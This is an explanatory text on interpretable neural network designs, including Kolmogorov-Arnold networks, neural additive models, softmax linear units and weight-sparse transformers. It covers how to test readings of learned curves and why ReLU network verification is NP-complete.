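The first term is a fixed base function, usually SiLU, x · sigmoid(x), which is a smooth function similar to ReLU. The second term is a spline. The user divides a range of inputs, called the grid, into G intervals, and each B is a fixed bump-shaped function made of polynomial pieces of degree K. Training adjusts the coefficients c and the two scale factors.

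With the usual K = 3, each bump has a height of 2/3 at its centre, 1/6 one interval away and zero from two intervals onwards. The spline's height at a grid point is therefore a weighted average of three coefficients. For example, coefficients of 0.2, 0.8 and 0.5 give a height of (0.2 + 4 · 0.8 + 0.5)/6 = 0.65. Changing one coefficient alters the curve only within two intervals of the bump's centre, unlike moving a control point in Sun's network.

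Depth and width let a KAN combine features in ways that the individual plots do not make obvious. A KAN of shape [2, 2, 1] can multiply two numbers, because

xy = ¼(x + y)² − ¼(x − y)².

Its six plots are four straight lines and two parabolas. A reader who knows the identity recognises a product, but one who sees only the plots may well not. KAN 2.0, a later version by the same group, adds neurons that multiply. Two of these neurons are enough to compute x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₃x₄, the function that no network with two of Sun's units can equal. One multiplies x₂ by x₁ + x₃, and the other multiplies x₃ by x₄.

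The grid determines how much detail the spline can represent. With G = 5 a connection has eight spline coefficients, and with G = 50 it has 53. Training can start with a coarse grid and switch to a finer one. *KANLib* (2026) describes this step as projecting the learned spline onto the new grid. If the new grid splits each old interval into equal parts, the new spline can reproduce the old one exactly.

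Hidden sums can drift out of the grid during training. Gaonkar (2026), in *Kolmogorov Arnold Networks and Multi-Layer Perceptrons*, observed this in a KAN for images, where outputs left the standard range of −1 to 1. Beyond the grid, the spline is zero and only the base function remains, so the network behaves like an ordinary one with SiLU activations. KAN software therefore moves the grid from time to time to cover the inputs that occur. Readers of a plot should check that its horizontal range matches those inputs.

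### From curves to formulas

A trained KAN usually has more functions than anyone wants to read. *Constitutive Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks in Finite Element Model Updating* (2026), which looks for formulas for the energy stored in stretched rubber-like materials, describes the usual two steps for reducing it. The first is pruning: score how much each connection and neuron contributes, and delete those below a small threshold. The second fits each remaining curve with

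ω₁ · f(ω₂z + ω₃) + ω₄,

where f comes from a fixed list of familiar functions, such as the sine or the exponential. Replacing the curves changes the network, so the constants need another round of training afterwards.

Bagrow and Bongard prune during training instead. They multiply each function by a gate, which should end up at 0 or 1, and add a penalty of (log n)/n for every open gate, where n is the number of training examples. A function stays only if it lowers the mean squared error by more than this penalty, which is 0.0069 with 1,000 examples and 0.046 with 100. This sets a definite threshold for deleting a function, but the threshold's meaning depends on the scale of the output.

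They tested every combination of gates on the connections, extra connections that skip layers, and a choice of the layer at which the network stops. Gates alone were not enough, but gates combined with a way to select the depth produced much smaller networks with equal or better accuracy on formula-fitting, forecasting and real-world data. A builder who wants a readable KAN should therefore let training choose the number of layers as well as the connections.

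The remaining curves may still not mean anything. Gaonkar found no recognisable patterns in the splines of an image network's convolutional layers, which apply the same small set of functions across the picture. Even a clear formula may change between training runs, as discussed in the next section.

### FastKAN and the width of a bump

B-splines are slow to compute. Li's *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks are Radial Basis Function Networks* (2024) introduced FastKAN, which replaces them with Gaussian functions at fixed centres. *Adaptive RBF-KAN* (2026) writes each one as exp(−r²/(2h²)), where r is the distance from the centre and h is the width. FastKAN thus puts Scardapane's kernel functions on the connections instead of the neurons.

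The two kinds of bump are hard to tell apart if h is 0.6 grid intervals and both have the same height.

| Distance from the centre, in intervals | Cubic B-spline | Scaled Gaussian |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| 0.5 | 0.479 | 0.471 |
| 1 | 0.167 | 0.166 |
| 1.5 | 0.021 | 0.029 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.003 |

The Gaussian never reaches zero, so changing a coefficient affects the whole curve, if only slightly. It also matches B-splines only on an even grid, because B-splines become asymmetric on an uneven one and the Gaussian is always symmetric.

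*Making Gaussian Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks Reliable and Accurate* (2026) stresses how strongly such methods depend on the width h of the Gaussian bumps. A small calculation with all coefficients set to 1, which should give a flat line, shows why. With h = 0.6, the unscaled bumps add up to 1.51 at the centres and 1.50 halfway between them. With h = 0.2, the values are 1.00 and 0.09, so the plot shows a row of spikes that a reader could mistake for a property of the data. FastKAN also normalises each layer's inputs to keep them within the range the bumps cover, as *TabKAN* (2025) explains. This makes the plots harder to read, because each normalised input depends on the others in its layer.

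### Are KANs more accurate than ordinary networks?

Liu and colleagues claimed that KANs reach the same accuracy as ordinary networks with far fewer parameters, and *SW-KAN* (2026) still cites this result for formula-fitting and differential equations. *Scientific Machine Learning with Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (Faroughi, Mostajeran and colleagues, 2025) compares the two across scientific uses and finds that KANs are consistently more accurate and converge faster. It also lists computational demands and the tuning of settings as open problems.

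Scientific benchmarks favour splines because their target functions are often smooth and free of measurement noise. For such functions, a finer grid keeps reducing the error, and halving the interval cuts a cubic spline's error to about a sixteenth. In 2024 Runpeng Yu and colleagues compared KANs and ordinary networks on a wider range of tasks, with equal numbers of parameters or equal amounts of computation. Ordinary networks did better on tabular data, images, sound and text, while KANs did better only at representing formulas. That advantage also disappeared when Yu and colleagues gave ordinary networks B-spline activation functions. The gain therefore seems to have come from the flexible curves rather than from their position on the connections.

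*A Survey on Kolmogorov-Arnold Network* (Somvanshi, Javed and colleagues, 2024) reports that KANs lose accuracy on noisy data, and that the remedies, filtering the data or collecting more of it, take additional resources. A single spline illustrates why noise is a problem. If least squares fits p coefficients to n measurements with noise variance σ², noise shifts the fitted curve at those points by σ²p/n in mean square. For 200 measurements with σ = 0.2, the typical shift is 0.04 with 8 coefficients and 0.10 with 53, and the extra wiggles are noise. The formula is only a guide for a KAN, which nests its splines, but a builder with noisy data should keep the grid coarse.

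Bagrow and Bongard's 2026 results show that a KAN can shrink a great deal without losing accuracy. For a builder who wants readable functions, that may matter more than a small lead over an unreadable network. The results do not show which of the two types of network is better, because all eight test conditions are variants of KANs.

### Neural additive models

The most readable KAN has no hidden layer. With the shape [D, 1], it gives each feature one function and adds the results. Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues proposed the same arrangement in 2020 as the neural additive model, or NAM, with a small ordinary network in place of each spline:

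score = β + f₁(x₁) + … + f_D(x_D).

For a yes-or-no question, a sigmoid turns the score into a probability. Each small network has one input and one output, so a plot shows what it does even though nobody can read the network itself. The networks' outputs are added together, so if raising one person's age from 40 to 50 adds 0.3 to their risk score, it adds 0.3 for everyone. In a deeper KAN, by contrast, the effect of a first-layer curve depends on the functions in later layers. The additive form also makes it much easier to prove which features determine a prediction, as a later section explains.

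A neural additive model (NAM) cannot represent interactions between features. One example is the product x₁x₂ when each input is 0 or 1. Raising x₁ from 0 to 1 changes the product by 0 when x₂ is 0 and by 1 when x₂ is 1, but in any sum of one-variable functions the change is the same for both values of x₂. The best a NAM can do is (x₁ + x₂)/2 − 1/4, which is wrong by 1/4 at all four points. Its plots would show two rising lines, with no sign of the missing interaction.

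Real data often contain sharp jumps, for example where a rule changes at a certain age. An ordinary neuron needs a very large weight to produce a jump, and gradient descent takes many steps to get there. Agarwal and colleagues therefore designed exp-centred units, which compute

h(x) = f(e^w · (x − b)),

where f is ReLU, typically capped at 1. The slope grows exponentially with w, so w = 4 gives a slope of 55 and w = 7 a slope of 1,097. The unit rises from 0 to 1 over a distance of e^(−w), starting at b.

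The same property lets the units fit individual noisy examples, so NAMs that use them need strong regularisation, meaning penalties on complicated curves. It also makes plots less reliable. With w = 6.2, a unit completes its rise within 0.002, which is as narrow as each side of the dip that the 101-point plot in the first section missed.

### Softmax linear units

Language models need a different approach, since one function per input feature is of no use for text. Most are transformers, which process text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next one. They alternate attention layers, which pass information between tokens, with MLP layers, which consist of ordinary neurons. A designed activation function is meant to make each of these neurons respond to a single concept that a person can name.

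Many neurons appear to respond to several unrelated things. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. A common explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which has nothing to do with Kolmogorov's theorem: a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over several of them. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tried to discourage this with the function

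SoLU(u) = u · softmax(u).

Here u is the list of summed inputs for a whole layer. Softmax replaces each number uᵢ with e^(uᵢ) divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the numbers in u, which gives positive numbers that add up to 1. Each neuron's output therefore depends on the summed inputs of every neuron in the layer.

| Summed inputs | Outputs of the softmax linear unit |
|---|---|
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | (3.79, 0, 0, 0) |
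| (4, 1, 4, 1) | (1.90, 0.02, 1.90, 0.02) |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) |

A concept with its own neuron passes through the activation function almost unchanged, while one spread evenly over four neurons shrinks to a quarter of its size. Training therefore favors giving important concepts their own neurons.

Elhage and colleagues trained models with 1 to 64 layers, the largest with about 50 billion parameters. For each of five model sizes, they took 60 neurons from a standard model and 60 from a SoLU model, and mixed them so that the raters did not know which model each neuron came from. The raters, who were some of the paper's authors, spent one or two minutes on each neuron, looking at texts that strongly activated it. They marked a neuron as interpretable if a single rule or category explained at least 80% of the strongest activations.

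In models with up to 40 layers, the share of interpretable neurons rose from about 35% to about 60%. With 64 layers, it rose from 33% to 42%, or from roughly 20 neurons to 25, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The raters judged only the strongest activations, but a neuron may have one meaning when it fires strongly and several when it fires weakly. Elhage and colleagues later became more pessimistic about the measure for this reason.

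### How normalisation brought hidden features back

SoLU alone made the models much worse, about as good as standard models 30–50% smaller. Elhage and colleagues recovered the lost performance by adding layer normalisation after it, which subtracts the layer's mean and divides by its standard deviation. But normalisation also undoes SoLU's suppression of spread-out patterns. For the inputs (1, −1, 1, −1), SoLU returns (0.44, −0.06, 0.44, −0.06). Normalisation turns this back into (1, −1, 1, −1), so the next layer receives the pattern at full strength.

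Softmax divides all outputs in a layer by the same number, and normalisation removes any common factor. The model therefore computes exactly what it would with the one-variable function u · e^u followed by normalisation. This division changes only the intermediate numbers that the raters looked at.

Elhage and colleagues checked for hidden features in a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right". One of them sorted about a thousand examples from before and after normalisation. After normalisation, many more of the weak activations were unrelated to those words. The check was informal and not blinded, but they considered the effect too striking to be an accident. They concluded that SoLU makes some features easier to see and probably others harder, and that someone who examined only its outputs could wrongly believe they had found every feature.

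### Sparse weights instead of special functions

Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, make the connections readable instead. They train transformers with most weights forced to zero, so each neuron has only a few connections. To find the circuit for a simple task, they then delete every part of the model that the task doesn't need. These circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those from standard models with a similar pretraining loss.

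They also ran the opposite test, in which removing only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task, so the circuits are necessary as well as sufficient. Elhage and colleagues had no comparable test for their neurons, and a rater's guess about what activates a neuron does not show what the model uses it for.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in such models can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models. But sparsity reduces capability, and Gao and colleagues had trouble going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. They also trained "bridges", linear maps between a sparse model and an existing dense one, so that the more readable sparse model can help explain the dense one.

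### Do language models need special functions at all?

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argues that ordinary neurons are mostly readable as they are. Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles" and estimates that about 90% of the poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. In the last layer of InceptionV1, an older image model, almost no neurons were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the size and training data unchanged.

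Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and says that the percentages depend on how many weak activations one counts and on what counts as a single job. Past estimates support this. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues found about 35% of neurons in standard models interpretable, while a 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found 1.7% by its most generous measure. The models, tools and thresholds all differ, so these figures can't show how much neurons themselves have changed.

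In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic in November, Shone and Dunlap (2026) look at what a neuron contributes to the output rather than what activates it. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. This is a narrower claim than one meaning per neuron, because a neuron can make the same contribution for unrelated reasons. For example, one neuron adds the name "John" in texts about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and also in texts about the Gospel writer. A description of what activates that neuron did not mention John.

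An explanation can also be long even when its neurons are readable. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) kept only the most active neurons for each token and set the rest to zero. In one model, keeping 320 of 4,096 neurons raised the loss by 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same limit to 23 models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed per token grew about twentyfold. Even if a person could understand every neuron, the explanation of a single prediction would get longer as models grow.

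Reading the connections is a separate problem. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, still treat neurons as polysemantic. They add that even between perfectly readable units, some connections are irrelevant or harmful side effects of passing many signals through a narrow channel. Cammarata's percentages do not address this problem, which weight-sparse training targets directly.

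Ordinary neurons already do fairly well for practical monitoring. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that selected neurons generally detect harmful text better than keyword search, though usually not as well as classifiers trained for the purpose. The case for SoLU has therefore become weak. SoLU raised the share of interpretable neurons, but that share now looks high without it, the gain was small in the largest model, and SoLU hid some features.

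The case for KANs and NAMs is different because their curves are exact. A spline with eight coefficients can go into a verification query, unlike a verbal description such as "this neuron responds to words for left and right", which has exceptions nobody has counted.

| Function or design | What becomes readable | Known cost |
|---|---|---|
| Piecewise linear unit | A plot of straight pieces for each neuron | The horizontal axis is a mixed sum; the slope jumps at hinges |
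| Adaptive spline or kernel function on a neuron | A smooth plot for each neuron | The horizontal axis is a mixed sum; more numbers to overfit |
| NEWRON | Threshold rules such as "at least two of six" | Sigmoids only approximate the rules; up to 2ⁿ cases at the output |
| Uninorm-type function | One parameter between AND and OR | Inputs must be degrees of truth |
| KAN with B-splines | A plot for each connection, sometimes a formula | Slow; sensitive to noise and to inputs outside the grid |
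| FastKAN | The same, with faster computation | Depends strongly on the bump width; normalisation mixes inputs |
| NAM | The full effect of each feature on the score | No interactions between features |
| Exp-centred units in a NAM | Sharp jumps in a feature's effect | Jagged curves that can fit noise |
| Softmax linear unit | More neurons with a meaning people can name | Hides other features; little gain at 64 layers |
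| Weight-sparse transformer | Small circuits and many single weights | Lower capability; hard to scale |
| Ordinary activation function | A description in words for most neurons | The share depends on thresholds; more neurons per prediction in larger models |

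## Reading the learned functions and testing the reading

Most people who read plots of learned functions take a tall curve to mean that the feature is important, and a rising curve to mean that more of the feature raises the output. Sun and colleagues read their banknote classifier this way, and the network is small enough that we can see where this reading goes wrong.

### The banknote study

The data set contains 1,372 genuine and forged banknotes, each described by four numbers. Three are the variance, skewness and kurtosis of a picture of the note after a wavelet transform, which separates coarse from fine detail. The fourth is the picture's entropy, a measure of its irregularity. Sun and colleagues rescaled each number to lie between −1 and 1 and added a fifth input of random noise to see how the network would handle it. The target output is 1 for a genuine note and 0 for a forged one,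 and a note is classified by which target the network's output is closer to.

They split the notes at random in a ratio of 7 to 3 and used the smaller part as both validation and test set. After about 120 of the 1,000 training passes, the network classified every note in both parts correctly. They report 99.2% accuracy for a support vector machine, a standard classifier that finds the boundary with the widest margin between two classes. On roughly 412 test notes, that difference is about three notes. Even a perfect score on 412 new notes would only show, with 95% confidence, that the true accuracy is above 99.3%. The score here is weaker evidence if they used results on these notes to choose any settings, as people normally do with a validation set.

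Sun and colleagues consider unit 1 more decisive because its outer curve covers a range of about 0.8, compared with about 0.25 for unit 2. They find that variance, skewness and kurtosis have the most effect in unit 1, while kurtosis dominates in unit 2, where its curve changes rapidly between 0 and 0.5. They conclude that entropy has no notable impact because its curves are narrow in both units. They dismiss the noise input too, noting only that its curves "over-fit the data". They also conclude that lower skewness makes the network more likely to accept a note as genuine.

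The conclusion that lower skewness means a genuine note holds for most notes at best, because the skewness curve in unit 1 falls a little before it rises. By the chain rule, the effect of skewness on the unit's output is the slope of this inner curve times the slope of the outer curve. If the outer curve slopes the same way throughout, the effect reverses where the inner curve turns. If the outer curve also turns, the direction of the effect depends on the other four inputs as well.

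### One network, many sets of curves

The same network can also have quite different curves. Take a unit with two inputs,

Φ(φ₁(x₁) + φ₂(x₂)).

Adding a constant c to φ₁ and subtracting it from φ₂ leaves the sum unchanged, and therefore the output too. Multiplying both inner functions by a number a makes the sum a times as large, and replacing Φ(u) with Φ(u/a) cancels this:

Φ((a·φ₁(x₁) + a·φ₂(x₂)) / a) = Φ(φ₁(x₁) + φ₂(x₂)).

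The exact formula for the maximum of two numbers contains such a unit, ½|x₁ − x₂|, with inner functions x₁ and −x₂ and outer function ½|u|. Scaling the inner functions by a = 10 and shifting them in opposite directions by c = 3 gives 10x₁ + 3 and −10x₂ − 3, and the outer function becomes |u|/20. For the input (3, 2), the sum is 33 − 23 = 10 and the output is still 0.5, although the first inner curve is ten times as steep. Setting a = −1 flips every inner curve, also without changing the output. Whether an inner curve rises or falls can therefore be interpreted only together with the outer curve.

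The banknote network has 13 free constants of this kind. In each of the two units, five constants come from moving an inner curve up or down and sliding the outer curve sideways to compensate, and a sixth comes from stretching all five inner curves together. The thirteenth comes from raising one outer curve and lowering the other by the same amount. Gaussian-process curves allow the stretch exactly but vertical shifts only approximately, because every curve returns to zero far from its control points.

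Liu, Chatzi and Lai (2025), in *On the Rate of Convergence of Kolmogorov–Arnold Network Regression Estimators*, study networks with this layout. They prove that centring the curves, which means shifting each one so that its average is zero, removes the freedom to shift them but not the freedom to rescale them. For a single unit, also fixing the curves' total size makes the inner curves unique except for a common sign. The proof requires continuous functions, at least two inner curves that are not flat, and an outer curve that always rises or always falls. They leave the case of several units open.

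A second unit can bring a new kind of freedom, as this identity shows:

x² + y² = (0.8x + 0.6y)² + (0.6x − 0.8y)².

On the left, one unit uses only x and the other only y, while on the right both units use both inputs. In both versions, the inner functions are straight lines and the outer ones are parabolas, and centring and rescaling cannot turn one version into the other. The two networks agree on every input, yet someone reading the left one would report that each unit handles its own feature, and someone reading the right one would report that each unit mixes the two.

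Liu, Chatzi and Lai prove that if the true function has the network's form, the predictions of the best-fitting network approach that function as the sample grows. The fitted curves may still never converge, because each larger sample could produce the same curves with the opposite sign.

### When a curve's range misleads

Because each unit's scale is free, the ranges of inner curves can't be meaningfully compared across units. Inner curves within a unit share the same scale, so their ranges can be compared, but their effect still depends on the outer curve. Suppose the outer function is the sigmoid σ(10u), the inner curves of features 1 and 2 have ranges of 1 and 0.1, and other features determine where the sum u starts.

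| Feature varied over its whole range | Sum inside the unit | Output | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.993 to 1.000 | 0.007 |
| Feature 2 | 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.993 to 0.998 | 0.004 |
| Feature 1 | −0.5 to 0.5 | 0.007 to 0.993 | 0.987 |
| Feature 2 | −0.05 to 0.05 | 0.378 to 0.622 | 0.245 |

Feature 1's inner curve has ten times the range of feature 2's, but where the outer curve is flat, that whole range changes the output by only 0.007. Where the outer curve is steep, feature 2 changes the output by more than thirty times as much and moves it across 0.5, which reverses the classification. Sun and colleagues dismiss entropy because its inner curves are narrow, but narrowness alone does not justify that conclusion.

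The ranges of the outer curves are a better guide, since their heights add up to the output. But unit 2 can still change the class. If unit 1 contributes 0.4 to a note's output and unit 2 contributes anything from 0 to 0.25, the total lies between 0.4 and 0.65, and the class depends on unit 2's contribution. The two ranges add up to 1.05, so unit 1 cannot take the output from 0 to 1 by itself.

Developers of KANs have met the same problem when deciding which functions to delete. The original method scored a function by its average absolute size. *KAN 2.0* (2024) points out that a large function contributes nothing if the rest of the network ignores it, and tests the old score on

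y = (x₁² + x₂²)² + (x₃² + x₄²)².

All four variables are equally important here, but the old score ranked x₃ and x₄ above x₁ and x₂. The replacement score is calculated backwards from the output. *Scientifically-Interpretable Reasoning Network (ScIReN)* (2025) gives a connection's score as A · E/N, where E measures how much the connection's output varies over the data, N measures how much the neuron it feeds varies, and A is that neuron's score. A neuron's score is the sum of the scores of its outgoing connections.

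Stretching all the inner curves of a unit multiplies E and N by the same factor, so the new score doesn't depend on the free scale. A unit with a flat outer curve also gets a score near zero. Within a unit, however, E alone still determines how the score is divided among the features. If features 1 and 2 in the table vary over their ranges in similar ways, feature 1 scores about ten times as high, no matter where the outer curve is steep.

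Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Shift-Invariant Attribute Scoring for Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks via Shapley Value*, tested how much such scores depend on the data used to compute them. They trained KANs with five hidden neurons on four formulas, with inputs between −1 and 1, and scored the neurons on that range and on each half of it. Over 50 runs per formula, the standard ranking of the neurons changed considerably between ranges. The ranking stayed consistent when they scored each neuron by its Shapley value, which is its average contribution over all the groups of neurons it could be added to. Networks pruned using this ranking also had lower errors after retraining.

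But a consistent ranking may still be wrong, since a neuron may matter more in one half of the range. Fan and colleagues define a group's contribution as the network's average output when only that group is active. In a network with one hidden layer and one output, the contributions add up, so a neuron's Shapley value is the average height of its outgoing curve. Adding 5 to one outgoing curve and subtracting 5 from another changes both scores by 5 but leaves the network's output the same, so the score depends on one of the free constants. The score is also zero for a neuron that raises half the outputs by 1 and lowers the other half by 1.

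### Is there a trade-off between accuracy and readability?

Sun and colleagues found that the loss fell as they added control points or units. They argue that these additions also make the network harder to understand, because users overlook small variations in a curve and confuse the roles of several units. They expect this difficulty to grow linearly or even exponentially, but they report no measurement of what users understood.

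Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots*, asked people to rate the mental effort of reading plots of learned functions. A generalised additive model (GAM) adds up one function per feature, as a NAM does. The researchers chose 144 curves from 1,120 that three kinds of GAM had produced on 20 real data sets. They recruited 83 people and kept the 57 who answered all five questions about line graphs correctly. At least 12 participants rated each plot, from 1 (very, very low effort) to 9 (very, very high).

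The best predictor was the number of kinks, meaning local highs and lows. Its logarithm explained 86.4% of the variance in the average ratings, with the formula

effort = 1.724 + 1.377 · ln(1 + number of kinks).

A curve that zigzags through six control points has about four kinks and a predicted effort of 3.9. With twelve control points, it has about ten kinks and a predicted effort of 5.0. Effort rises with detail, as Sun and colleagues expected, but each additional kink adds less than the one before. This may be partly because the scale stops at 9.

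Kruschel and colleagues tested only half of the claim, because they removed the labels and showed each curve without context. They did not measure what happens when someone has to combine twelve curves in two units. They also point out that effort is not the same as understanding, although in a preliminary analysis more participants misread values from the plots with higher predicted effort. The results imply that a builder can probably add a few control points without demanding much more effort from the reader, but none of these studies measured how much effort another unit adds.

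The trade-off also depends on how well the builder prunes. Bagrow and Bongard got smaller KANs without losing accuracy, as described above, though they too count functions and do not test readers. In *Softly Symbolifying Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025), about 61 of the 448 connections in a network for predicting concrete strength remained active, which still leaves far more plots than anyone can take in together.

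### Do the curves and formulas recur?

Sun and colleagues show the curves from a single training run. A second run could produce the same function with different curves, for the reasons above, or a different function that fits the data equally well.

This second problem affects even additive models, in which centring removes the free constants. If two features have nearly equal values throughout the data, adding any smooth function h to the first curve and subtracting it from the second barely changes the fit. *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models* (2023) uses this freedom by approximating the whole set of nearly optimal models, so that experts can adjust the curves to match what they know without losing performance. If part of a curve's shape changes from one good model to the next, the data do not establish that part.

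Smooth curves do not show that training found something simple, either. In *Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks for Small Language Models* (2026), all 884,736 functions in the feed-forward layers of a KAN language model can be plotted, and representative ones look smooth and simple. But the grid has only two intervals, so each function is a weighted combination of the same six functions (five B-splines and SiLU), and any weights would give similarly simple curves. The proposed test is to train with finer grids and check whether the curves stay simple. The same caution applies to the banknote curves, because the Gaussian-process kernel favours smooth shapes from the start.

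Fitting formulas to the curves adds another source of instability. The standard procedure fits each curve separately, and several candidate functions may fit almost equally well over a short range.

| x | 1 − x²/2 | cos x | e^(−x²/2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 0.25 | 0.969 | 0.969 | 0.969 |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 0.878 | 0.882 |
| 3 | −3.500 | −0.990 | 0.011 |

If the data lie between −0.5 and 0.5, a small change in the learned curve can turn a parabola into a cosine. This hardly affects predictions within that range, but a scientist would take the cosine as evidence of a periodic process.

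*In-Context Symbolic Regression for Robustness-Improved Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (Sovrano, Losavio and colleagues, 2026) measures how much the outcome depends on routine choices. It uses ten physics formulas as targets, with up to 2,000 training points each and a list of 25 candidate functions. It compares the standard procedure with one that inserts each candidate into the network, retrains the whole network for 100 steps and keeps the candidate with the lowest overall error. The second procedure needs much more computation, because trying all 25 candidates takes 2,500 training steps per curve.

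With three random seeds, the standard procedure had a mean squared error of 1,310 on one target, with a standard deviation of 2,210. A standard deviation that large relative to the mean is possible only if one of the three seeds accounts for nearly all of the error. The in-network procedure had an error of 0.74 ± 0.39 on the same target. Sovrano and colleagues also varied the width, the strength of regularisation and the number of pruning rounds. The in-network procedure had the lowest median error on seven of the ten targets, and on six of those it was significantly better statistically than the standard procedure. On the other three, fitting the curves of a FastKAN separately worked best.

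These figures measure prediction error. Sovrano and colleagues report that the standard procedure for extracting formulas often returned different ones after minor changes, but they compared the formulas only by inspection and left a numerical measure of agreement to future work. Their results show that the standard procedure is unreliable, but not how often a better method returns the same formula.

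*KAN-SR* (2025) does count recovered formulas, and tests how the count changes as the data become noisier.

| Noise level | Easy formulas | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.3% | 60.0% | 12.0% |
| 0.001 | 80.0% | 45.0% | 8.0% |
| 0.01 | 76.7% | 45.0% | 8.0% |
| 0.1 | 53.3% | 25.0% | 4.0% |

Without noise, KAN-SR is strong compared with the next-best method, which recovered 60.0% of the easy formulas. But with the smallest amount of noise, KAN-SR recovered about a seventh fewer easy formulas and a quarter fewer medium ones. Each of these tasks has a correct formula to find, which may not be true of banknotes. A short formula fitted to a network trained on banknotes could therefore be only a convenient approximation.

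### A checklist for reading the plots

Someone with a trained network and its plots can test a reading in four steps.

1. Retrain the network several times, with different random seeds and different splits of the data. Include runs with a finer grid or more control points, to see which shapes come from the chosen curve family.

2. Fix the free constants before comparing runs. Centre each inner curve over the data and slide the outer curve to compensate. Rescale the inner curves of each unit so that their mean squares add up to 1, and choose the sign so that the same curve rises in every run. Centre the outer curves too, and collect their averages in a single constant. The order of the units is arbitrary, so match them up first. If the curves still differ, compare the networks' outputs, because two units may have divided the same function differently.

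3. Measure changes in the output instead of the heights of curves. For the noise input of the banknote network, one could take each of the 1,372 notes, try 101 noise values from −1 to 1, and record the largest change in the output and the number of notes that change class. That takes 138,572 evaluations of a very small network. The largest change found this way is only a lower bound.

4. Test outside the data. Mark on every plot where the data lie, then extend the curve past both ends. Look for combinations of features that never occur together, even if each value is ordinary by itself. Where possible, keep back a whole region of the data during training and check whether the reading, or the fitted formula, still holds there.

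## How the activation function decides whether verification is possible

Proving that the noise input never moves the network's output by more than some tolerance δ requires a finite calculation that covers infinitely many inputs. Testing noise values on every banknote cannot prove this, because it checks only finitely many. The network's activation functions determine whether there is a method that can always carry out such a calculation.

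### Decidable and NP-complete

A yes-or-no problem is decidable if a single algorithm answers every instance correctly in finitely many steps. An instance of the verification problem is a network and a query, so decidability means that a sound and complete verifier exists. An undecidable problem may still have many easy instances.

Complexity theory studies how the number of steps needed to solve a decidable problem grows with the size of the instance. A problem belongs to the class NP if every "yes" answer has a short certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time, that is, in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the size. The standard example is satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. For the formula "(a or b) and (not a or not b)", one certificate is "a true, b false". A problem in NP is NP-complete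 if every other problem in NP can be translated into it in polynomial time. A fast algorithm for one NP-complete problem would therefore give fast algorithms for all of them, but nobody has found one or proved that none exists.

In *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023) define a verification query as the question of whether some input and its output together meet a condition, which usually describes unwanted behavior. A "yes" answer then means that a counterexample exists, and the counterexample itself is the certificate. No comparably short certificate is known for a property that holds, so proving a true property can be much harder than refuting a false one.

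### ReLU networks have finitely many cases

A ReLU is either on, passing its sum through, or off, returning zero. If we fix which ReLUs are on and which are off, the network's output is a linear function of its inputs, and the inputs that produce those states must satisfy a set of linear inequalities. Maximizing a linear function under linear inequalities is a linear program, which computers can solve in polynomial time.

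Bollig's maximum network has three ReLUs, which receive x₁ − x₂, x₂ and −x₂, so there are 2³ = 8 combinations of on and off. The last two neurons cannot both be on, and both are off only when x₂ = 0, so four combinations are enough to cover all inputs. If x₁ and x₂ both lie between 0 and 1, x₂ is never negative, and two combinations are enough.

| First neuron | Inputs | Output | Largest output |
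|---|---|---|---|
| On | x₁ ≥ x₂ | (x₁ − x₂) + x₂ = x₁ | 1 |
| Off | x₁ ≤ x₂ | x₂ | 1 |

This proves that the output never exceeds 1. The quick method in the first section, which bounded each neuron separately, could only prove that it never exceeds 2.

A network with n undecided neurons can have up to 2ⁿ cases, which is about a million for n = 20 and 2 × 10⁹⁰ for n = 300. Isac and colleagues cite proofs that ReLU verification is NP-complete even for simple properties, although some restricted kinds of network can be verified in polynomial time. The problem is in NP because the neurons' on/off states for a counterexample form a certificate that a linear program can check.

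It is as hard as any problem in NP because a small network can encode a logical formula. Give each logical variable an input between 0 and 1, with 1 for true. For a clause such as "a or b or not c", add the neuron

ReLU(1 − a − b − (1 − c)).

When the inputs are all 0 or 1, this neuron returns 1 if the clause fails and 0 if it holds. The network also has a term a − ReLU(2a − 1) for each variable's input a, which is the distance from a to the nearer of 0 and 1. The output is the sum of all these terms, and it is 0 exactly when every input is 0 or 1 and every clause holds. If the formula has no solution, the output is at least 1 everywhere, because any fractional input that lowers a clause's term raises its own distance term by at least as much. The property "the output is always positive" therefore has a counterexample exactly when the formula has a solution, so a fast verifier could also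 be used to solve satisfiability problems quickly.

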